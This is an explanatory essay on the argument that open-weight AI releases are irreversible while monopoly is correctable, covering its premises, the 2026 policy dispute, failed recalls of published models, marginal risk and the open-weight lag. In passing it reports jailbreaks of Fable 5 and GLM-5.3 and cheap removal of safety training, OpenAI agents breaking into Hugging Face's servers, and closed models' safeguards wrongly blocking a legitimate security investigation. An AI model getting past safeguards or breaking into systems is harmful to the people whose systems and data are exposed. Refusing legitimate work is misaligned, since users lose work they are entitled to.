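# Irreversible weight release and reversible monopoly: the asymmetry argument about open AI models

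## The argument, its premises and who makes it

The asymmetry argument is a position in the debate over whether AI developers should publish their models for anyone to download. It applies to models whose publication would help competition but might also enable serious misuse. A developer can never take back a dangerous model after publishing it. If it keeps the model private, it may come to dominate the market, but governments have restrained dominant companies before and could do so again. Proponents conclude that withholding the model is the safer mistake, because any monopoly can be dealt with afterwards. Developers face this choice each time they finish a model, and governments face it when they decide whether to restrict publication.

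A trained model consists, for practical purposes, of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also separates open models from closed ones by access to the weights. Under *hosted access*, the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can watch how people use the model, limit how much they use it, cut off an abuser, tighten the safeguards, or shut the model down. A developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone else has downloaded.

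The case for publishing is partly about market power. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the most capable models, yet they grant that open weights reduce dependence on a few providers, lower barriers to entry and spread economic value beyond the incumbents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the evidence, judged that open weights are likely to increase competition among firms that build applications on top of models, but that the effect on competition among model developers is more uncertain.

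The case against releasing weights is misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with malware or pathogens, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusal away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

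1. Nobody can undo the release of weights.
2. A developer can undo withholding, by releasing later.
3. If withholding causes *concentration* (control of AI development or supply by a few firms), governments can correct it later, by antitrust or otherwise.
4. In the meantime, people will learn more about the risks.
5. Between a reversible error and an irreversible one, one should prefer the reversible error unless it costs much more.

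So developers should withhold for now.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the decision itself, and together they are nearly a truism: a developer who withholds a model today can publish it tomorrow, but cannot take it back once it is published. But reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. If a developer withholds a model for three years and then publishes it, the release does not restore the startups that would have built on it in the first year but folded or never began without it. Premise 3 has to cover those effects. Without it, the argument shows only that withholding keeps the option to publish open, not that withholding is a mistake that can be corrected.

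Premise 3 also involves a second actor. A developer can publish late on its own authority, but no developer will break itself up. A company that reasons "withhold now, correct later" takes the first step itself and leaves the second to a court or legislature, which may have to overcome opposition from that same company's lawyers. A government that restricts publication can, at least on paper, take both steps itself. The argument therefore suits a government somewhat better than a developer.

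Premise 4 matters because if a developer will know no more about a model's dangers next year than it does now, delay just postpones the same gamble. Testing, experience with hosted models and research on safeguards all give some reason to expect that it will know more. But learning may not require withholding the weights, since a government can also wait and learn with publication as the default. As Toh and Jain recount, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew.

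Because premise 5 includes the words "unless it costs much more", anyone who uses the argument must compare the size and likelihood of two harms. A long monopoly over an important technology could well do more harm than a modest but permanent increase in petty fraud. The comparison also assumes that withholding the weights prevents the misuse, which it may not if a rival publishes a similar model a few months later.

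### A strong version and a weak one

People who appeal to irreversibility can mean two things by it. On the strong version, once someone shows that a release might enable serious misuse, the fact that nobody can undo it is enough to decide against release, whatever the benefits. On the weak version, irreversibility raises the standard of evidence, so a developer who cannot correct a mistake afterwards should examine the risks more carefully before release.

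The strong version would rule out all publication, because all publication is irreversible. Nobody can take back a published chemistry textbook or a small translation model. Toh and Jain accept the publication of weak models because a modified copy could do only limited harm. To allow the translation model but not a dangerous one, a defender of the strong version must consider how severe and how likely the harm would be. Irreversibility then becomes one consideration among several, which is the weak version of the argument. The strong version would also forbid both releasing and withholding a model if withholding turns out to have irreversible effects.

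Many people hold the weak version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every step before release matters more because open-weight releases are irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can contain these models after release, and that the right response is to release in tiers and invest in safeguards rather than choose once and for all between open and closed.

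Even critics of precaution accept part of this. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, grants that open models may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers dangerous capabilities only after release. It still argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce by less burdensome means. If necessary, it would accept a requirement that developers obtain outside evaluations before release and document a considered decision. A supporter of the weak version might ask for much the same procedure. The two sides disagree about what to do when the evaluations are inconclusive, as they often will be. The commentary would allow the release, because it holds that restrictions need confident evidence; a supporter of the weak version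 would delay it until the evidence improved. A regulator who set the standard of evidence high enough could turn the weak version into something close to a ban, and irreversibility alone does not determine how high that standard should be.

### Who asserts which premise

Almost everyone in the debate accepts premise 1. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says there is no "undo" function if significant harms follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a section headed "Sharing model weights is irreversible". *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a regulatory regime that permits the release of catastrophically dangerous systems may lose the option of restraining them later, because it is prohibitively hard to verify that every copy of a model is gone. The remaining control would be to police the hardware that could run the model.

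Premise 3 is much harder to find in print. People generally make the full argument by taking the permanence of release from the safety literature and assuming, often without saying so, that ordinary politics can handle a monopoly. Perhaps the nearest published wording is in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe. It argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who claims one leads to the other needs to explain why the available means of correction fail. It does not predict that correction will work, and adds in the same passage that neither concentrated nor widely diffused access is automatically safe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes some doubt about the premise, with the remark that "antitrust moves slowly" offered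 as a reason why the risk of concentrated power stays significant over a five-year horizon.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are among those who come closest to making the whole argument, but they propose something different. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they give the most forceful statement of the misuse half, comparing model weights to a bioweapon "cookbook" that anyone can exploit indefinitely once it is public. They argue that publicly releasing weights that could help people make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are much more likely than states to build bioweapons. They propose an international agreement, modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention, against publishing models that match an expert virologist. The restriction would apply from a particular level of capability upward, and the case for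 it rests as much on the scale of the harm as on its permanence.

Hendrycks and colleagues also offer a variant of premise 4. They write that keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors is not a permanent solution, but that it gives governments time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. In premise 4, the benefit of delay is time to learn about the risks rather than time to prepare for them. Preparation may be the better reason for delay, since a stockpile is useful even if the model's risks remain just as uncertain.

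*Superintelligence Strategy* does not offer premise 3, however. It discusses a monopoly held by a state, which it does not treat as correctable, and warns that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". It proposes preventing such a monopoly through the threat that rival states would sabotage any project that sought one. A court might still be able to split up a company that held a monopoly, but anyone who cites the paper for the asymmetry argument needs another source for premise 3.

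In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) argues that attackers find weaknesses much more easily in an open system, and that once it is released its developer cannot fix it against newly discovered ones, as the host of a closed system can. He asks readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and suggests that those who find the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the weights of an AI that matches human experts. His general principle is close to premise 5, since he argues that uncertainty and high stakes call for precaution. He thinks it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later if the delay gives us control over the risks, though that remark is about AI development as a whole. He said that publishing the open models that existed when he wrote was plausibly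 doing more good than harm to safety, because it let academics do safety research. He wanted elected governments, not chief executives, to decide when that stops being true.

Bengio takes concentration of power seriously, but his answer to it does not depend on premise 3. The computing cost of the most advanced systems keeps growing, so he expects few organisations to be able to train them, "giving them immense power". He doubts that publishing weights would solve this, since using and adapting a model still takes expertise and few could train the next one. He wants the law to require these organisations, from the start, to give outside interests a real say in how they are run and to submit to public scrutiny. Trustworthy researchers would get controlled access to the code without being able to take it away. He does not suggest letting power accumulate and breaking it up afterwards. He also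 observes in the post that legislation and regulatory bodies take many years, if not decades, to set up. He means this as a reason to start regulating now, but it is equally a reason not to count on a quick correction later.

### The dispute of July 2026

Much of this became public in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build its own by *distillation*. Distillation means training one model on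 the outputs of another. They also report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions against Chinese companies that use distillation, and that technology companies began to fear a ban on open weights.

On 24 July, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter signed by 25 companies (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's copy of the letter lists Meta, IBM and the French developer Mistral among them. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI, which sell hosted access to closed models, had joined over the first weekend. That left Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

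The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) makes a broad competition case for open weights, arguing that they create rivalry among model developers and in cloud services, chips and applications, keep customers from being locked in to one provider, and spread gains from AI that would otherwise be concentrated in a few hands. The signatories explicitly concede premise 1, acknowledging that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still reject prohibition, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can fail too, in ways outsiders cannot detect, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

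The letter thus denies that withholding is safer. Its signatories do not attack premise 3, though they could have argued that a monopoly in AI would be impossible to dislodge. They warn against "premature restrictions" that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, but do not say whether a government could undo that mistake.

Anthropic's absence drew accusations, including one from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the company was using safety to protect its business from competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that such models are a "public good" when they have no dangerous capabilities. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use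 cases". He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and said he feared the opposite in biology.

Amodei asserts premise 1. He says open-weight models potentially pose a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and because once released they "cannot be withdrawn". But he does not conclude that weights should be withheld as a rule. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asks instead for export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. The testing requirement is the weak version of the argument, applied to open and closed models alike. In his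 view, whether open models carry extra risk, and whether developers can reduce it, should emerge from the tests "rather than be decided in advance".

He also does not say that governments could correct concentration later. He acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his aim. The concentration of power he fears most is an authoritarian government using superior AI to achieve "permanent military superiority", and he considers it irrelevant whether the models have open weights. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he thinks at least one kind of concentrated power could be permanent.

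However, his statement does not say what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay of August 2026, called his position ambiguous for a related reason. He supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right, a binding testing rule could keep the best open models unpublished even if nobody votes for a ban.

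The same essay recommends the reverse order, in which open models spread first and governments restrict them after the first serious harm. It reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights and says they should remain so. It argues that pre-emptive action is worth the political downsides only where waiting for a first warning would be too late, which it thinks is true of takeover by a superintelligent AI but not of criminal hacking. Bioterrorism is a harder case, and the essay concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a very large attack might become possible before a small one has served as a warning. This policy assumes that the rules can be changed later, whereas the asymmetry argument assumes that the market can. The policy is weakest on premise 1, because a ban passed after the first attack would apply only to models not yet published,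 and people would still have copies of the model used in the attack.

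## What publishing weights makes permanent

Premise 1 holds that nobody can undo the release of weights, but a release has several effects, and some last longer than others. People keep copies of the model, and the developer loses control over what they do with them. Both of these effects are close to permanent. Users also gain an advantage over people who lack the model, which fades as newer models and better defences arrive. Some users may do harm with the model, and whether that harm lasts depends on its kind. An administrator can patch a hacked network, for example, while nobody can reverse a pandemic. The asymmetry argument depends on the danger being lasting, which the permanence of the copies does not establish by itself.

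### Three attempts to take a model back

Recalling a model means removing it from use everywhere, which is much harder than taking down one copy or download page. Microsoft made one of the quickest attempts. In April 2024 a team of its researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The team withdrew it about a day later, explaining that they had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a check for hateful or offensive output that the company required before release. Other users had already downloaded the weights and soon put copies back on Hugging Face, as the model's licence allowed. Commercial hosting services went on to offer it.

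In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a format in which the people who download a file also supply it to others. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but there was no central server to shut down, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. A developer who shares weights only with selected recipients therefore runs some risk that they will become permanently available, as published weights do.

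In August 2024, the startup Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, almost two years after publishing it, without giving a public reason. Software that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until users pointed it to an identical copy that volunteers had uploaded elsewhere on the site. By then people had also made thousands of modified versions, none of which depended on the original page.

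All three models outlived the takedown, WizardLM-2 after only about a day in public. An obscure model that nobody has downloaded would presumably disappear along with its page, but a model has to be useful to be dangerous, and people download useful models quickly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after OpenAI published it in 2025. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for versions altered this way, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

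These altered versions also weaken any assurance the developer gained from testing before release. Toh and Jain point out that a safety evaluation covers one particular model. Other people can then fine-tune that model (train it further for a new purpose), merge it with others or connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and nobody has to evaluate the result before using it. They can also upload the new version for others to modify. With each round of changes, the models in use differ more from the one the developer tested, and it becomes harder to tell who is responsible for them.

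### A hosted model withdrawn and restored

A host can see at least some misuse and respond to it. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. In June 2026 the US government tested a host's strongest power, which is to withdraw a model from everyone at once.

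Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

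The order responded to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. In Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic also reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says that this blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more innocent coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

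The host withdrew its model on the day it was told to, changed the safeguards for all users and brought it back within three weeks. GLM-5.3, by contrast, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so it might be worth having an outside laboratory repeat the tests. Whatever the true rate is, Zhipu can add a better classifier only on its own servers, and people who run a downloaded copy will have it only if they choose to install it.

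Switching a model off prevents further use but does not undo the effects of earlier use. Customers had Fable 5 for three days before it was withdrawn, and they kept any code it had written for them and any vulnerabilities it had found.

The people who lost access were also mostly lawful users. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow potential flaw in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It says governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, and that this process was neither. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the order was an unpublished letter and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. At that month's G7 summit, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that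 American AI companies would themselves suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Lawfare describes the order as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Competitors saw it as an opportunity. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a highly permissive licence almost immediately afterwards and promoted it as a model any enterprise could download and run on its own hardware. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

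A company's ordinary safeguards can also block legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate using closed models. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports, so the staff turned to open-weight models. Once weights are published, neither the developer nor its government can stop a hospital or a security team from using them, just as the developer can't stop a criminal. Irreversibility is therefore a benefit of release as well as a drawback, and some users would pay for it.

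### How the advantage fades

A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 will be able to do everything in 2036 that it could do in June 2026. But many kinds of misuse depend on having an advantage over someone else, and that advantage can shrink even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that finds software flaws is most valuable to an attacker while the people defending the software have nothing as good.

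That lead can be short. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June. By 17 September, CAISI was describing GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had therefore led open-weight models in cyber capability for about three months at most, and perhaps for less, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in between. In its full assessment, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put it four to seven months behind them. Defenders with access to those closed models therefore already had more capable models than GLM-5.2's users on the day of its release.

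Defences can also improve in the meantime. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it described the model as the first that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later with strong abilities of the same kind. Once developers fix a flaw and users install the fix, GLM-5.3 cannot help anyone exploit it. Fasano and colleagues still judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

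The "if" in that argument matters a lot, because finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. A small hospital that has not updated its systems for three years is about as exposed to a three-year-old model as it was when the model came out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that defenders have to guard every way in while an attacker needs only one, and that today's AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to fully trust them inside the systems they most need to protect. It cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. Users may also get more out of an old model than its developer did, by training it further or giving it better tools. A model's advantage therefore probably fades more slowly than its ranking falls.

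The leaked LLaMA weights still exist, but having them gives hardly any advantage today. In March 2023 they were among the most capable weights the public could get. That July, Meta published a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, and people had little reason to look for the leaked files any more.

The comparison with locks does not hold for some harms. Suppose that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. It would remain just as capable of this after a better model came out, and the person would not need to be ahead of anyone to succeed. A public health agency with a stronger model could not stop an infection with the model alone. Reducing the danger would require better defences, such as checks on who can buy the materials, or vaccines and protective equipment that work against an unfamiliar disease, and these take longer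 to build and distribute than a software update. The advantage that a release gives to someone misusing this sort of capability may therefore last for many years.

### Whether the harm can be repaired

The harm a model causes can outlast the model's usefulness, or be repaired while copies of the model still exist. Cyberattacks can cause both lasting and repairable harm. A company can restore its files from a backup and close the hole that the attacker used, but it cannot make stolen medical records private again or bring back patients who died because a hospital's systems were down. A fake sexual image of a real person is also a file that strangers can copy, so the victim has the same trouble recalling it as the developer has recalling the weights. A pandemic is the extreme case, since the deaths are permanent and the pathogen may keep circulating long after the first outbreak.

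Some simple arithmetic shows how the fading of a model's advantage and the permanence of harm work together. Suppose that a release adds an amount of harm H in its first year, and that the harm in each later year is a fixed fraction r of the harm in the year before. The total over all time is

H + rH + r²H + … = H / (1 − r).

Copies of published weights are permanent, but the total harm they cause depends on how quickly the yearly harm falls. If it halves every year, the total is twice the harm of the first year. If it falls by a tenth every year, the total is ten times the harm of the first year. If it never falls, the total keeps growing for as long as people use the model.

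The same reasoning applies to a single catastrophe. Suppose a release creates a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic in its first year. If that chance halves every year, the total chance of a pandemic stays below 2%. If it remains at 1% a year, the total reaches about 40% over fifty years. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure r for a real model with any confidence, but they show why a supporter of the asymmetry argument should care so much about defences. Permanent copies are most alarming when the danger hardly fades and the harm can't be repaired, which is why biological weapons fit the argument much better than ordinary cybercrime does. Petty fraud fits it worst, because banks adapt and can often refund victims.

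### What can still be done after release

Governments still have options after weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, meaning things that people still need and that someone else can refuse to supply. A person who already has the weights no longer needs the developer, but may still need a download site, a cloud provider, chips or a laboratory.

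Download sites are the easiest place to restrict a model after its release. Hugging Face can remove a page in minutes, which makes the model harder for casual users to find. Removal may also break software that depends on the page, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. It doesn't delete copies on private computers, and it does little to stop anyone willing to use a torrent or a site in another country. Takedowns are probably most useful against versions that people have altered for abuse, where even a small inconvenience may deter some casual users.

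Governments can also make a model legally risky for businesses. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on the company and an executive order that would make American firms liable for hosting Chinese models. Such measures could deter large cloud companies, which have a lot to lose. But if the aim were to prevent misuse, they would reach the wrong people, since criminal groups don't worry about legal compliance. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* also raises the practical difficulty of applying a ban to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a model that an American startup has improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. It recommends that regulators and prosecutors pursue harmful conduct rather than code.

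Another option is to stop the next release. Just Security explains that the Biden administration's export controls on model weights applied only to closed models, and argues that controls on open models would probably be porous and ineffective. Governments have since become more interested in the idea. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. By October it had proposed new controls, which Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads as a sign that China can shut off the supply rather than a decision to do so.

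Restricting the release of successor models would not remove existing copies. It would still reduce the danger somewhat, because attackers without a successor would have to rely on an ageing model while defences against it improved. This works only for harms where the attackers' advantage fades. If a published model can already help someone make a pandemic pathogen, blocking its successor would be too late to prevent that harm.

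Hardware may be the most important chokepoint for the largest models. These need far more memory and computing power than an ordinary computer has, so most people who download one would have to rent or buy specialised machines to run it. Export controls on chips can make it more expensive to build a large private system, and cloud providers can refuse customers or cut them off. Cloud providers therefore have some of the power that the developer gave up, provided they know what their customers are running. American law has done little to ensure this. The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud providers report certain foreign customers who train large models, but the rule never took effect, and it covered training models, not running published ones.

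Hardware controls also weaken over time. Engineers can compress a model so that it needs less memory, usually with some loss of quality, and each generation of chips makes the same computation cheaper. A well-funded group can buy its own machines and avoid the cloud. The controls hardly affect small models, as hobbyists showed by running LLaMA on their laptops.

The remaining controls target the harm and do not depend on the model. Özcan and colleagues call for stronger cybersecurity standards at power grids and nuclear facilities, and for more rigorous screening by companies that make DNA to order. Each of these defences would need its own experts, as well as time and money. But a company that screens its orders can catch a dangerous sequence whether the customer got it from a downloaded model, a hosted model or a textbook.

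## How much one release changes when rivals also release

Even though nobody can recall a published model, any one release may change little if rivals also release. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and four months later a rival publishes one that is just as capable. The capability is then permanently available anyway, and the developer's restraint has delayed it by only four months. If most releases are like this, a typical release only changes when a capability becomes permanently available.

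Rival releases can greatly reduce the risk that any one release adds. In the earlier example, releasing the model adds a 1% chance of a pandemic every year, or about 40% over fifty years. If an equivalent open model would have appeared four months later anyway, publishing the first one adds only four months of risk, or about a third of a percentage point. The expected harm is therefore much smaller, but the harm from a pandemic that began in those four months would be just as irreversible.

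### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave this comparison its usual name, *marginal risk*, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define it as the extra risk to society from open models compared with closed models, existing technology such as web search, or another reference point. An open model that explains a pathogen's biology adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it just as well.

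Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for anyone who claims that open models make a kind of misuse worse. The analyst should name the threat and who would carry it out, describe how serious it already is without open models, and describe the existing defences. The analyst should then show what open models add, consider how easily people could defend against the addition, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their preliminary analysis, open models added little to the automated search for software vulnerabilities but a lot to the making of fake sexual images, because a fine-tuned model lets an amateur depict a particular person.

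That was in February 2024, and later evidence has weakened the conclusion about vulnerabilities. A report from October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

The method of judging openness by its marginal risk has held up better than the verdict. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus in favor of this method. The result depends heavily on the baseline. A criminal could use a hosted model with the same abilities instead of an open one if he can easily talk it past its safeguards, but it's a poor substitute if the host would notice and ban him. Kapoor and colleagues therefore tell analysts to examine how well those safeguards work before assuming that a closed release is safer. According to *Frontier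 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models with such baselines systematically.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The reply depends on substitutes arriving soon. The usual evidence that they do is the *open-weight lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score of general ability. By that score, it found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months in October 2025, so the lag had grown slightly.

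Cyber ability is closer to the misuse that worries people. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by themselves. In the main test, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks.

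Later measurements do not settle whether the gap is closing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch's index, but warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index of general ability and found on 3 December that the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. All these figures might be too low, since developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It adds that outside providers sometimes run Chinese models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

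A substitute also only has to be good enough for what a particular user wants, even if it falls short of the best model. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, describes tests in which the evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated corporate networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost two or three dollars, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, and a criminal with many possible targets might well prefer the cheaper one.

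The open-weight lag is the right figure for a developer of closed models that is considering publishing its best one. Publication would make that capability permanently available perhaps four to seven months early, and defenders would lose what AISI describes as a window to prepare. For a developer that already publishes its models, the relevant figure is the time until another *open* model catches up, which can be much shorter. Moonshot had said it would release the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July 2026, about six weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 to itself, attackers might have waited only about six weeks for something better.

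### Who gets a substitute, and when

Some people can get a substitute for a withheld model much faster than others, and an average lag doesn't show this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. It separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from defenders, meaning the many organisations and volunteers who protect software. If a developer withholds its weights, a sophisticated adversary may still steal them, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Defenders with little money often lack these options, so withholding could delay them more than the adversaries it was meant to stop.

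Commey assumes that substitutes arrive at random but at a constant rate, λ_S per year for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a group with a rate of 2 waits six months on average. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add.

His Proposition 1 compares how long each group has the capability under withholding. If ρ is the discount rate, which makes later years count for less, a group's discounted time with access is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). This rises with λ, so withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted time with access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

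Proposition 2 concerns what a release adds by a particular date. At a constant rate, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so its chance of having one is 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the weights raises that chance to 1. The increase is e^(−λt), and if the model is worth an amount q to the group, then the expected capability that the release adds at time t is

q·e^(−λt).

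The release adds less as the horizon lengthens and as substitutes arrive faster. Commey works through two cases with a one-year horizon.

In one case, adversaries would wait an average of five years for a substitute (λ_S = 0.2) and defenders would wait eight months (λ_D = 1.5). The model is equally useful to both, with q = 1. The release adds e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, to the adversaries and e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, to the defenders. Adversaries gain 3.7 times as much because defenders would mostly have had a substitute anyway.

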